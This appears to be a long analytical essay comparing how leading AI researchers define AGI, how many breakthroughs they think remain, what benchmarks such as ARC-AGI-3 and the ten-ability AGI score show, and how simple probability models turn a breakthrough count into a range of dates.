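Others at his laboratory define AGI much less demandingly. Legg's minimal AGI only has to do what one would expect of an ordinary person, and he reserves "full AGI" for the whole range of human thought. In June 2026 fourteen Google DeepMind researchers published a paper, *From AGI to ASI*. According to Minute Mirror's *After AGI, What Comes Next?* (2026), the paper counts a system as AGI if it performs most cognitive tasks about as well as an average human.

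OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI in terms of work. Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* divides that definition into two requirements, that a system can do many kinds of work and that it can do so without a person directing each step. Both requirements can be tested, but Brockman didn't rely on such a test when he welcomed the AGI era. In a report that Siegler quotes, he called AGI a "mission concept or spiritual concept". The newsletter Tech Trenches' *OpenAI Changed the AGI Deal. Then Declared the Era* (2026) points out that the launch materials left out GDPval, OpenAI's own test of economically valuable tasks in 44 occupations. OpenAI did publish Astra's score of 41.4% on AutomationBench, which tests whether a model can automate a workflow of several steps.

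OpenAI's contract with Microsoft reportedly contained another definition of AGI, a system able to generate at least $100 billion in profit. This definition measured commercial success, so a company could conceivably meet it with a narrow product that sold very well. Tech Trenches reports that, since April 2026, OpenAI's revenue-sharing payments have no longer depended on whether it has reached AGI.

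Karpathy told Patel that he still used OpenAI's early definition of AGI, which covers any economically valuable task. He considered leaving out physical work a large concession, since he guessed that only 10 to 20% of the economy is knowledge work that can be done from home. But his ten-year estimate was for agents that do this kind of knowledge work, so he could expect AGI by his own definition later than 2035.

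Amodei, too, has described more than one target. Free Press Journal (2026) repeats a report that at Davos in January 2025 he predicted AI better than almost all humans at almost everything in two to three years. This is an easier target than his "country of geniuses", because a system could be better than almost all humans at physics without being able to win a Nobel Prize for it.

### Which Einstein test Hassabis proposed

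Hassabis's best-known test for AGI is to train a system only on what people knew before one of Einstein's discoveries and see whether it makes that discovery on its own. Reports differ on which discovery because he has used at least two.

In September 2025 he proposed a cutoff of 1901 and asked for special relativity, Einstein's 1905 theory of space and time, according to the transcript in The Singju Post's *AI, Creativity, and a Golden Age of Science* (2025). In his conversation with Manyika, the cutoff is 1910 and the discovery is general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, completed in 1915. Zaruko's *The Einstein Test* (2026) reports that he moved the cutoff to 1911 in an interview in Bangalore on 17 February 2026, and again asked for general relativity. The general relativity version has the better claim to be called the Einstein test because it is later and he published it under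 his own name.

程 (2026), in *被谷歌下架的哈萨比斯，对AGI改口了*, says that Hassabis proposed the 1901 version in February, and that the system must produce all of Einstein's famous 1905 papers, including those on the photoelectric effect and Brownian motion. This account seems to combine the date of the Bangalore interview with the test from the previous September. The extra papers make the test harder than the one in the September transcript.

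The choice of version changes what the system has to do. With a cutoff of 1901, its training data would include the experiments that failed to detect the Earth's motion through the ether, and it would have to reject the idea that time passes at the same rate for everyone. With a cutoff of 1910, the data would also include special relativity and Einstein's 1907 argument that a person in free fall feels no gravity. The system would still have to conclude that gravity is the curvature of space and time, and find the equations. It could check them against Mercury's orbit, which astronomers already knew turns by about 43 arcseconds a century more than Newton's theory predicts.

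A pass would be impressive under either version of the test, but a failure would be hard to interpret. Current methods need trillions of tokens, and far less text than that survives from before 1911, so a system might fail because it had too little to learn from. Nearly every physicist alive in 1910 would also have failed, so the test is a good measure of invention at the highest level but a poor measure of the abilities ordinary people have.

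When Manyika asked whether we would recognize AGI by a battery of tests or by some unmistakable spark, Hassabis said we would need both. He would want several examples of real invention, such as new physics or a game as elegant as Go, before he considered a system a candidate. Then he would want an exhaustive search for gaps in its abilities.

In the same conversation he said that for the next decade or so scientists should think of AI as a tool, with human experts supplying the conjectures and hypotheses. But a system that met his definition of AGI would supply its own. Taken literally, the remark implies that AGI will arrive in the mid-2030s, well after the two to three years he gave in October. He may have been giving scientists practical advice rather than a forecast. If he meant it as a forecast, he has since changed either his timeline or his definition of AGI.

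### An office worker that invents nothing

Suppose a company releases a system that can do remote office work for weeks at a time as reliably as a good employee. It has never come up with a new theory, and it can't control a robot.

| Target | Does the system meet it? |
|---|---|
| Legg's minimal AGI | Probably, if it is equally dependable at everyday thinking outside the office |
| An agent that Karpathy would hire | Yes |
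| OpenAI's charter | Only if "most economically valuable work" leaves out physical work, and the system outperforms people |
| Sutskever's learner | Only if it picks up new jobs by doing them, as people do |
| Karpathy's AGI | No, because it can't do physical work |
| Amodei's country of geniuses | No, because Nobel Prize winners make discoveries |
| Hassabis's AGI | No, because it doesn't invent anything and, on his Davos definition, because it has no physical skill |

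If this system arrived in 2028 and the first one capable of real invention arrived in 2033, Legg could say that AGI came in 2028 and Hassabis that it came in 2033, even if they agreed about every experiment. They could also count the breakthroughs differently. If scaling alone produced the office worker but invention needed one or two new ideas, the right count would be zero for minimal AGI and one or two for Hassabis's kind.

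Brockman and Hassabis may differ partly because they mean different things by AGI. Astra could count as AGI if the term means a system that does a great deal of valuable work, but it might not if the system must produce a new theory of physics.

Different definitions of AGI don't explain why Amodei and Karpathy disagree, however. Amodei's target, a country of geniuses, is much harder to reach than Karpathy's, a competent intern, yet Amodei's hunch was for 2029 at the latest and Karpathy estimated about 2035. If they had used the same target, their dates would have been further apart. Karpathy has since changed his mind about coding agents and might now give an earlier date, but in the winter of 2025–26 the two men expected different things from the same technology.

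Amodei and Hassabis also disagreed in substance at that time. Both set a standard that includes invention, but Hassabis's range of dates began about two years after the point at which Amodei expected even odds of success. Robotics may explain some of the gap, since the "geniuses" Amodei describes work through a computer. By October, Hassabis's range overlapped with Amodei's.

The comparison with Sutskever is less clear, because a system could meet either man's target without meeting the other's. A system with enormous knowledge and a long context window might do Nobel-level work and still be a poor learner by Sutskever's standard. His "superintelligent 15-year-old" might learn quickly but know too little at first to replace anyone. Either system could therefore arrive years before the other.

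### Several missing abilities, one or two breakthroughs

Hassabis's count of missing breakthroughs looks inconsistent with his list of missing abilities. In September 2025 he named creativity, reasoning, consistency and continual learning as missing, but bet on "one or two missing breakthroughs". In April 2026 he told Y Combinator that AGI would require all the abilities still unsolved, according to StationLM's transcript. The AI Corner (2026) quotes him from the same interview as saying that "one or 2 things" might be missing, and then lists four gaps.

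Part of the explanation is that some items on the list overlap. *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on what's still needed for AGI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, notes that Hassabis sometimes seems to use "long-term memory" and "continual learning" interchangeably. If they are the same problem, the list is one item shorter. A single idea, such as a good method of storing experience in the weights, could also close several distinct gaps.

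Other items may describe results that better components would produce. For example, a system would presumably become more consistent if it learned from its mistakes and checked its reasoning, without a separate part for consistency. Invention may also partly depend on other abilities, since Hassabis told Manyika that a system would need to overcome its problems with reasoning, memory and consistency to pass his test. But he also said that we don't fully understand how creativity works in human experts, so he can't be sure that solving those problems would lead to invention.

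Some gaps may need only engineering or more scale. Hassabis allowed for this in September when he said that "maybe scaling will get us there". Changes outside the model can also make a large difference. Business Standard reports that Astra scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 with software that let it keep its reasoning from one move to the next, but 62.7% on the standard version of the test, which discards that reasoning. Someone who saw only the lower score might have concluded that the model lacked an ability, when much of the difference came from what the software let it remember.

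A little arithmetic shows that his numbers can fit together even if no idea closes more than one gap. Suppose there are four gaps, and each independently has a probability *p* of needing a breakthrough. The chance that none of them does is

(1 − *p*)⁴.

In April, Hassabis estimated a 50% chance that known methods will be enough. If the four missing abilities are equally likely to need a breakthrough, independently of one another, his estimate implies a chance of about 16% for each. If any breakthroughs are needed, there is then a 76% chance of needing just one, a 21% chance of two, and a 3% chance of more. Hassabis could therefore name four missing abilities, give even odds that known methods will supply them all, and still say that at most one or two big ideas remain. He hasn't given a probability for each gap, and the gaps are unlikely to be fully independent, so this shows only that his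 statements are compatible.

Reporters often skip this step and count the gaps themselves. For example, heise online's *Google DeepMind CEO* reported from Davos that AI still needs several breakthroughs and listed three: continual learning, more efficient context windows and long-term planning. But in the same interview, the CEO told Kantrowitz that he expected one or two.

### Whether the reasoning models of 2024 count

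The number of breakthroughs remaining also depends on how big an idea has to be to count as one. OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1 are the hardest recent cases to classify, because they combined existing methods.

Hassabis's examples support counting new combinations of older methods as breakthroughs. He told Manyika that he wouldn't be surprised if AGI still needed a small number of breakthroughs on the level of Transformers or deep reinforcement learning. Deep reinforcement learning combined older methods. At Stanford, in a talk transcribed by McDowell (2026), he recalled that before DeepMind's work on Atari games, researchers had used reinforcement learning mostly on toy problems. His team added deep learning so that the program could learn from the 20,000 pixels on the screen. For months it couldn't win a single point at Pong. The breakthrough was getting the combination to work, and one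 could say the same of o1.

But the reasoning models kept the existing network design, and Amodei sees them as more scaling. Reasoning also stayed on Hassabis's list. He named it as a weakness in September 2025, a year after o1, and in April 2026 he called *long-term* reasoning unsolved. If o1 was a breakthrough, it improved reasoning without solving it, and a future breakthrough in continual learning might also be partial.

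Other people's counts also depend on whether the reasoning models are classified as a breakthrough. Altman thought in 2023 that one breakthrough was missing, and it has arrived only if those models count.

Karpathy's number depends even more on what counts as a breakthrough. He wanted three to five further updates to the training algorithms. If each is about as large as the addition of RL for reasoning, and that addition was a breakthrough, he expects more breakthroughs than Hassabis does. If it was ordinary progress, he may expect none, as Amodei does, though their dates for AGI are many years apart. Amodei's count could also rise above zero, since Anthropic is working on continual learning, and a new training method for it could be as large a step as o1.

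Hassabis gave his estimate of "one or two" more breakthroughs after the reasoning models had appeared, so it can't include them. But the estimate depends on whether he would call the next idea of that size a breakthrough. He has said that one or two "tweaks" might fix some of the faults in reasoning, and someone who counts o1 as a breakthrough might also count a successful tweak.

It can also take years to see how important an idea is. Hassabis said at Stanford that probably the only scientific surprise for him in the previous 15 years was how effective Transformers turned out to be for language. The 2017 paper that introduced them was about machine translation, so a researcher counting breakthroughs that year could reasonably have seen it as only an improvement in translation.

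## Whether the missing abilities need a discovery or engineering

Two people who define AGI the same way can still disagree about whether ordinary engineering will give current models the abilities they lack or whether someone first has to invent something. A paper and an essay from October 2025 go through the missing abilities one at a time in an attempt to narrow this disagreement.

### Ten abilities, scored and graded

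Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, describe AGI as an AI that can match or exceed a well-educated adult in the breadth and quality of its thinking. They took their list of ten broad abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists derived from a century of statistical work on intelligence tests. Each ability counts for 10% of a system's total score. The score leaves out physical skills and isn't meant to predict how much work a system could automate.

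Khoja and Hiscott (2025), in *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*, then graded the gaps by the size of the advance each would need. The grades, from smallest to largest, are business-as-usual research and engineering, a "standard breakthrough" about as big as the first reasoning models, and a paradigm shift on the scale of the pretrained Transformer. Adam Khoja is also an author of the paper, and Hendrycks helped to draft the essay, so the essay and the paper aren't independent.

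| Ability (10% each) | GPT-4 | GPT-5 | Advance needed, according to Khoja and Hiscott |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% | Not graded, as models already do well |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% | Not graded |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% | Not graded |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0% | 7% | Business as usual |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% | Business as usual |
| Long-term memory storage | 0% | 0% | Standard breakthrough |
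| Long-term memory retrieval | 4% | 4% | Business as usual |
| Visual processing | 0% | 4% | Business as usual |
| Auditory processing | 0% | 6% | Business as usual |
| Speed | 3% | 3% | Business as usual |
| Total | 27% | 57% | One standard breakthrough, no paradigm shift |

Most of these grades are based on extending a trend. On part of SPACE, a test of spatial reasoning, GPT-4o scored 43.8% in May 2024 and GPT-5 scored 70.8% in August 2025, while people average 88.9%. At that rate, models would reach the human average in about ten months. The grade for world modeling is based on much less evidence. On IntPhys 2, which tests whether models can tell if the events in a video are physically possible, the best models did only slightly better than chance, so there was no trend to extend. Khoja and Hiscott expect general progress to raise this score too, whereas LeCun thinks world modeling requires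 replacing language models.

They make an exception for long-term storage because models are frozen after training. But they don't think the problem is a complete mystery, and they quote Amodei's August 2025 remark that many ideas "very close to the ideas we have now" might solve it.

Some of the storage tests are easier than the phrase "continual learning" suggests. In one, the system has to recall an address that the user mentioned earlier in the day, and in another, the plot of a film from the previous weekend. A system that kept good notes could pass several of these tests without changing its weights. Hendrycks and colleagues would call that a "capability contortion", meaning the use of a strong ability to cover for a weak one. They argue that very long contexts take a lot of computation, overload the model's attention and fail on tasks that need weeks of accumulated information. So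 whether raising the score from zero requires a discovery depends partly on whether the score is for the model alone or the whole system around it.

Equal weights also make memory look like a small part of the problem. If GPT-5 had perfect long-term storage and nothing else changed, its score would rise only from 57% to 67%. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, doubts that a system which retains nothing between sessions can be called generally intelligent at all. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) rescores the same results with a geometric mean,

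*G* = (*x*₁ · *x*₂ · … · *x*ₙ)^(1/*n*),

which falls to zero if any single score is zero. The paper apparently substitutes a very small number for each zero. GPT-5's four working-memory scores of 100, 0, 25 and 50 then have an ordinary average of 43.8% but a geometric mean of 1.9%. On this kind of measure, engineers could perfect nine abilities and gain very little until somebody fixed the tenth. Hendrycks and colleagues accept much of the criticism. They say that a system with 90% overall and nothing for storage would suffer from a form of amnesia, and they recommend reporting all ten scores.

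Neither publication has had a full update. In August 2026 the website of Hendrycks and colleagues still listed scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5. A newer model would probably do better in at least one area, since GPT-5 scored zero on working out unstated rules from feedback, which is much of what ARC-AGI-3 tests. Khoja had forecast a 50% chance that a public model would score above 95% by the end of 2028, and an 80% chance by the end of 2030. He later wrote that the latest models made him more confident of this forecast. A system can't score more than 90% without long-term storage, so he must expect at least half of that problem to be solved in time.

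A list like this can only include gaps that somebody has noticed. Patel wrote in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* that researchers have repeatedly solved what they thought was the last bottleneck, such as general understanding or reasoning, and found that they still didn't have AGI. He expects this to happen again, and guesses that by 2030 the labs will have made a lot of progress on continual learning and he will be saying that they "also need X, Y, and Z". The list also leaves out original discovery, because few well-educated adults have ever produced a new theory.

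### Notes, long context and learning on the job

The engineering answer to the memory problem is to leave the model's weights unchanged and improve what goes into its context window. *Prosaic Continual Learning* describes how this might work. A model takes in perhaps a dozen novels' worth of information while doing a task. At the end it writes short notes that it should always remember, such as a company's preferences, along with summaries and more detailed documentation to consult when necessary. Developers already do this, though not very well yet. According to the essay, they don't just train the model on each day's work because that risks making it forget things, and because a day's work contains so little useful data that the model can learn only a tiny amount.

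Longer context windows would reduce how much a model has to summarize, which is a large part of Amodei's case. Epoch AI's *The huge potential implications of long context inference* reports that context lengths have grown 30-fold a year. At that rate, a window of a million tokens would reach 20 million, about six months of full-time reading, in less than a year. That growth rate is hard to reconcile with Patel's remark in February 2026 that windows had stayed in about the same range for two years. Epoch AI also says that such long contexts will be too slow or too expensive without a lot of progress in chips and algorithms.

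In *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner*, published in June 2025, Patel (2025) says users can teach a model only through written notes, which Patel thinks is the wrong kind of learning. The essay compares this to teaching the saxophone by notes alone. A student makes one attempt, and at the first mistake the teacher sends her away and writes down what went wrong. The next student reads the notes and tries to play Charlie Parker. Nobody will learn the saxophone this way, however good the notes become, because a player improves by blowing, listening and adjusting.

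He had spent more than a hundred hours building tools for his podcast, and rated models five out of ten at tasks such as tidying transcripts and choosing clips. The models improved within a session. If he rewrote the first few paragraphs of an essay, the model's suggestions for the next one became good, but it lost that understanding by the end of the session. Summaries preserved only part of it. Even in programming, where nearly everything is text, Claude Code would sometimes undo an improvement that had taken a lot of work, because its summary had left out the reason for the improvement.

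In December Patel described a dinner with a biologist and an AI researcher. The biologist had been looking at slides and deciding whether a dot was a macrophage, a kind of immune cell. The researcher said it would be easy to train a model to do this. Patel argued that the training would have to be repeated for the next laboratory, which prepares its slides differently, and for hundreds of other small judgments that make up a job. He accepts that training a model once on tools everyone uses, such as web browsers, makes sense. But even if engineering can solve each of these tasks, solving all of them that way may cost too much.

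The saxophone is an unfair example in one respect. Playing depends on fine control of the body, which is hard to describe in words, whereas an editor's choices leave records. A model that could consult every past edit would have much more information than a written summary provides. Somebody could test whether it could turn those examples into taste by giving one model a year of an editor's decisions and comparing its next hundred choices with those of a new employee.

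Patel gave even odds that by 2032 an AI will learn any white-collar job as easily and quickly as a person. He expects continual learning to improve gradually, like learning within the context window, which GPT-3 first showed to be powerful in 2020 and which developers are still improving. He predicted that a lab would probably release something called continual learning in 2026, but that reaching the human level could take another five to ten years. If he is right, the breakthrough that Khoja and Hiscott expect could arrive on time and still leave years of improvement to come. Their storage tests are also much easier than Patel's standard, so a model could pass them in 2028 and still not be a good video editor until 2032.

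### What GPT-6 Astra gained from keeping its reasoning

The clearest evidence in 2026 for an engineering fix came from ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games. A model plays through a harness, software that shows it the state of the game and passes back its move. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explained why its GPT-5.6 Sol had done so badly. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move. The model could see its past moves and some brief notes but not the plans behind them, so it had to work out the game again each time. Once the history passed 175,000 characters, the harness also began deleting the oldest part.

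OpenAI changed both settings, keeping the reasoning and replacing deletion with compaction, in which the model continues from a summary of the earlier conversation. Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it used one-sixth as many output tokens. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48%. People can finish all the games, but the score also depends on how few moves they take.

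Similar settings helped GPT-6 Astra even more. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results on games that are not public:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | With OpenAI's own context management |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The weights were the same in both columns, so the software made the difference. It also mattered far more than how long the model reasoned about each move. With reasoning effort set to none, Astra scored higher with OpenAI's context management than at maximum effort on the standard harness. The best run with OpenAI's settings also cost less, about $19,000 against $26,000. Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* reports a similar gain for a weaker model, Claude Opus 5, which went from 30.16% to 99.95% with the company's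 harness. This is a vendor's claim about its own product, so it deserves less weight than ARC Prize's results.

So engineers supplied much of what Astra seemed to lack without changing the model, but notes work unusually well in these games. ARC Prize says that the games have fixed rules and definite goals and don't represent the open-endedness of the real world. Astra could write down nearly everything that mattered, such as which control turned which part, in its own compact shorthand. Patel can't write down his audience's taste that way. The games also don't require a player to remember anything for months. And once a model scores 99.9%, the test can't reveal any remaining weaknesses.

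ARC Prize keeps the standard harness because it thinks a future AGI should be able to solve each game when given all the necessary information and left to decide what to write down. On that view, Astra's 62.7% shows a real weakness in choosing what to remember, the skill Hassabis wants better memory to provide. OpenAI could reply that nobody uses its models under those conditions.

The published figures also show a large gain that did not come from the harness. After Astra's release, many reports compared its 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, but The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that those scores came from different harnesses. The fair comparison is on the standard harness, where Sol scored 7.8% and Astra scored 62.7%, a gain of 55 points. Changing the harness added another 37 points, and OpenAI's explanation of the two settings accounts only for that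 smaller gain.

### Experiments that change the weights

Hassabis told Kantrowitz that Google's Personal Intelligence, released that January, was a first step towards an assistant that knows its user, but that it should eventually go deeper than putting a person's data in the context window. Published experiments have achieved part of this.

Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Adapting Language Models*, had a small model read a passage, write its own study material about it and then train on that material. Without seeing the passage again, the model answered about 47% of questions correctly, up from 33% before the training. When it did this for one passage after another, its answers about the earlier ones got worse, a common problem known as forgetting.

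*End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context* (Tandon, Dalal and colleagues, December 2025) describes a model that sees only a short stretch of text at a time but keeps training on the text as it reads, so its weights store a compressed memory of earlier text. It predicted long texts about as well as an ordinary Transformer and, at 128,000 tokens, ran 2.7 times as fast. It was much worse at finding an exact detail from earlier in the text, because compression discards such details.

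*Learning to Discover at Test Time* (January 2026), by Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues, uses reinforcement learning to train a model on a single hard problem while the model works on it. For a few hundred dollars per problem, an openly available model improved the best known bound on a question posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős and wrote faster code for graphics chips. The method aims for one excellent solution, so it doesn't matter if the model becomes worse at everything else.

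All three methods adjust the weights by gradient descent, which developers already use in training. This supports Khoja and Hiscott's view that the solution may be a new combination of familiar parts, as o1 was. But a person who learns a job keeps old skills, remembers particular details and applies new lessons to other tasks, and in each of these experiments the model failed to do at least one of those things. Reports about SSI's unreleased model describe a way to avoid the forgetting, but nobody has confirmed them. If somebody finds a method that does all three over months of use, most people would probably call it a breakthrough, even if it used only gradient descent.

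### Consistency over long tasks

Keeping a model's reasoning also makes it more consistent. Suppose a model has to work out a game afresh on every move and gets it right 95% of the time. Over 50 moves, the chance that it misreads the game at least once is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92%. A model that keeps its interpretation has to get it right only once. But a wrong interpretation may also persist, so the model needs a way to notice its mistakes.

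Astra could build such checks in another harness, PRO-LONG, which let it write and run code. For a maze with guards and moving patrols, it wrote programs to find routes, handle fights and predict the patrols' movements, and another to compare its predictions with what happened. This is roughly what Hassabis asked for when he said models should monitor their own thinking. The comparison works well in a game with fixed rules, where a failed prediction means the model has misunderstood something. It is less informative at work, where a prediction may fail only because a customer changed his mind.

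Some other inconsistencies also have ordinary causes. Khoja and Hiscott report that models did much worse on puzzles from an earlier ARC test when an engineer enlarged them without changing their logic. Models also score 15 to 40 points higher on a visual intelligence test when they get the problems as text. In both cases, the models seem to reason adequately but have trouble seeing the problems clearly. GPT-5 gave false answers to more than 30% of questions on a test of obscure knowledge, but Anthropic's models did so far less often. Developers can evidently reduce invented facts with known methods if they make it a priority.

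Models can remain unreliable as they become more capable. GPT-5.5 led a broad index of ability when OpenAI released it in 2026, but *OpenAI's latest model GPT-5.5 tops leaderboards* reports that it was also more likely to give wrong answers confidently. Time horizons have lengthened quickly, but the gap between the 50% and 80% horizons suggests that models still fail some fairly short tasks.

Sutskever would expect this pattern. If poor generalization causes most of the inconsistency, users will keep finding new faults even after developers fix the known ones. If the faults have separate causes, such as weak vision or discarded notes, new ones should become rarer as developers fix the known ones. The evidence from ARC-AGI-3 favours separate causes, but users' complaints that GPT-6.2 Astra misunderstands what they want fit Sutskever's view better.

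### Original discovery

AI companies have tried to engineer discovery by generating many candidates and keeping the best. Hassabis mentioned AlphaEvolve, a DeepMind system in which a language model proposes programs, an automatic test scores them, and the model varies the best ones. The approach needs a reliable test. Mathematical proofs have one, because the program Lean can check every logical step of a proof written in its language.

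In September 2026 OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a $1 million prize question about the equations of fluid flow. According to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems that stumped researchers*, the model found the solution in about 88 hours, and formalizing and checking it took another 17. On 6 October OpenAI published 722 manuscripts covering 372 groups of results. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reported that the company had given the model roughly 4,000 problems and published the results it considered significant. The average result took about as much computing as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro.

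The claims include a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which is an important open question in computer science, and a result about where the Riemann zeta function can be zero. The mathematician Alex Kontorovich says in Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out* that a human who proved the Riemann result would get "an instant Fields Medal".

Outsiders had checked few of these results by mid-October. Mint, citing Retraction Watch, reported that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts on 7 October, the day after the release, because of a sign error in one of them, and that it has revised 14 others. That is a low rate of correction for 722 papers, but it counts only errors found within days, and experts can take years to accept a major proof. The mathematicians who advise OpenAI haven't endorsed the findings. Many of the proofs have passed a check in Lean, which is strong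 evidence that the logic is sound, but a person still has to confirm that the formal statement means the same as the original problem.

In October 2025 an OpenAI manager wrongly said that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems from Erdős's list. It had only found existing solutions that the list's keeper had missed, as The Decoder reported in *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*. Hassabis called the episode "embarrassing". By contrast, mathematicians who have looked at the Navier–Stokes proof believe that it is correct.

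If most of the October results also turn out to be correct, they will show that a model can solve problems that experts had failed to solve for decades. They still won't meet Hassabis's demand that a system propose important conjectures itself. That demand is stricter than the standard mathematicians apply to each other, as Kontorovich's remark shows. Mathematicians give their highest honours to people who prove other people's conjectures, partly because a hard proof often requires new concepts.

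It is hard to tell whether the model's proofs contain such concepts. The Navier–Stokes manuscript is 166 pages long, and NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) quotes the Oxford mathematician James Maynard as saying that it has been very difficult to get any human understanding out of it. Javier Gómez-Serrano, who uses AI in his own research, thinks the proof could help the field after serious rewriting. It may contain a new idea that nobody has recognized, or it may be a very long calculation with familiar tools.

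Navier–Stokes is also a weaker test of originality than its fame suggests. Human mathematicians were already close, and Martin Hairer told NPR that everyone expected it to be the next prize problem to be solved. OpenAI says it started its model on these problems only after hearing that Anthropic had solved at least one. A mathematician working with an Anthropic researcher suggested that OpenAI's model might have drawn on his unpublished work, which OpenAI denies. Results on questions where nobody was making progress would be better evidence of originality.

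Nobody has a test for conjectures that works as well as Lean does for proofs. A program can check that a conjecture is new and holds in the first million cases, but not whether it is worth spending a career on, which mathematicians may need decades to find out. This makes it hard to use RL to train a model to propose good conjectures, and it is the kind of work Amodei himself is least sure about. A developer could perhaps reward conjectures that help to prove many other results, which a computer can measure. If that worked, engineering would supply part of what Hassabis wants. The same approach would be harder to use in physics, where a theory has to agree with experiments that may take years.

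### Progress without an announced new paradigm

No leading developer announced a new paradigm to explain the gains of 2026. The simplest explanation is that known methods produced them, through more computing power, better data, more RL and better software around the model. If so, people who said at the end of 2025 that certain abilities needed a discovery should be less confident about the ones that improved, especially solving hard problems in mathematics and learning the rules of an unfamiliar environment.

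Outsiders can't rule out other explanations, because developers publish little about their methods. OpenAI disclosed few details of how it built GPT-5.5 beyond the usual mixture of data and RL for reasoning. It hasn't named the model that wrote the mathematics manuscripts or published the prompts. Astra's 55-point gain on the standard harness could have come from a much larger training run, practice on similar games or an undisclosed training method.

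A hidden idea of that kind would mean that known methods had not been enough, as Hassabis suspected, but also that one of the breakthroughs he was waiting for had already happened. The number still needed would fall by one without anyone outside the company knowing.

Such secrets may not last long. Patel expects that when one lab makes some progress on continual learning, its rivals will use the product, work out how it was done, and copy it. After OpenAI released o1, DeepSeek took about four months to publish a method that gave similar results. If Astra depends on a new idea, other developers should find it, or something as good, within a year or so. If they catch up just by training larger models with published methods, that would be evidence that Astra did not depend on a new idea. But a training method is harder to copy than a product feature, because users see only its results.

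The gains were also largest where both sides expected them. Khoja and Hiscott had rated reasoning as an ordinary engineering problem, and Hassabis told Kantrowitz in January that the known techniques still had "plenty of headroom". All three singled out lasting learning from experience, for which the public evidence from 2026 consists of better notes, small experiments and an unconfirmed report about SSI. Amodei and Hassabis could both have predicted a year like this one, so it does little to show which of them is right.

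## From a number of breakthroughs to a date

Someone who knew exactly how many breakthroughs AGI still needs would not yet know when it will arrive. Researchers have to find the ideas, and a developer then has to scale them up and turn them into a working system. So

date of AGI = today + *W* + *S*,

where *W* is the wait for the last necessary discovery and *S* is the time the developer needs after that. The formula assumes that ordinary engineering will be finished by then. If as much of it remains as Karpathy thought in 2025, it could take longer than *W* and *S* together, and AGI would arrive later than the formula implies.

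### How long one or two discoveries might take

The simplest way to estimate *W* is to suppose that breakthroughs arrive at random but at a steady average rate, so the chance of one in the next year is the same however long people have been looking. Statisticians call this a Poisson process. If the rate is *λ* a year, the chance that a breakthrough arrives within *t* years is

1 − *e*^(−*λt*),

and the median wait is ln 2 / *λ*. Take a rate of 0.25 a year, or one every four years on average. Nobody has measured this rate, so for now it is only an assumption. It gives a median wait of 2.8 years, which is less than the average of four because a few very long waits pull the average up.

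Two breakthroughs take longer, but how much longer depends on whether people can look for both at once. Sometimes they can't, because the second problem appears only after someone has solved the first. The chance that two breakthroughs in sequence arrive within *t* years is

1 − *e*^(−*λt*) · (1 + *λt*).

If separate teams can look for both from the start, each at the full rate, the chance is (1 − *e*^(−*λt*))².

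| What AGI still needs | Median wait | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| One breakthrough | 2.8 years | 0.2 to 12 years |
| Two, sought in sequence | 6.7 years | 1.4 to 19 years |
| Two, sought in parallel | 4.9 years | 1.0 to 15 years |

The parallel case needs twice as many researchers. If one group splits between the two problems, and everyone works on the remaining problem once the other is solved, the median goes back up to 6.7 years.

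So even a known count leaves a range of more than ten years, and the ranges for different counts overlap a great deal. If two fields were identical except that one needed a single breakthrough and the other needed two in sequence, the field that needed two would still finish first a quarter of the time.

Breakthroughs may arrive more regularly than this calculation assumes, because a team that rules out wrong answers and sees partial results gets closer each year. That would make both very short and very long waits less common. But the calculation also treats the rate of breakthroughs as known, and uncertainty about the rate makes the range of possible dates wider.

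### What the record since 2012 supports

Past advances give some idea of how often breakthroughs happen, but the count depends on how big an advance has to be to qualify. The table lists ten candidates and, for each, the strictest of three standards it arguably meets. From strictest to loosest, the standards are that the advance gave the leading systems a new foundation, that it was about as big as Hassabis's examples (the Transformer, AlphaGo and deep reinforcement learning), and that most later systems of the same kind adopted it.

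| Year | Advance | Strictest standard it meets |
|---|---|---|
| 2012 | AlexNet, which made deep learning the leading method | New foundation |
| 2013 | Deep reinforcement learning on Atari games | As big as Hassabis's examples |
| 2014 | Attention, which lets a translation network look back at any word of the input | Widely adopted |
| 2015 | Residual connections, which make very deep networks trainable | Widely adopted |
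| 2016 | AlphaGo | As big as Hassabis's examples |
| 2017 | The Transformer | New foundation |
| 2018 | Pretraining Transformers on large amounts of text | Widely adopted |
| 2020 | Diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step | Widely adopted |
| 2022 | Chatbots trained on people's ratings of their answers | Widely adopted |
| 2024 | Reasoning models | Widely adopted |

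Over the 15 years from 2012 to 2026, the three standards give very different rates:

| Standard | Advances | Rate | Median wait for one more |
|---|---|---|---|
| New foundation | 2 | 0.13 a year | 5.2 years |
| At least as big as Hassabis's examples | 4 | 0.27 a year | 2.6 years |
| Widely adopted | 10 | 0.67 a year | 1.0 year |

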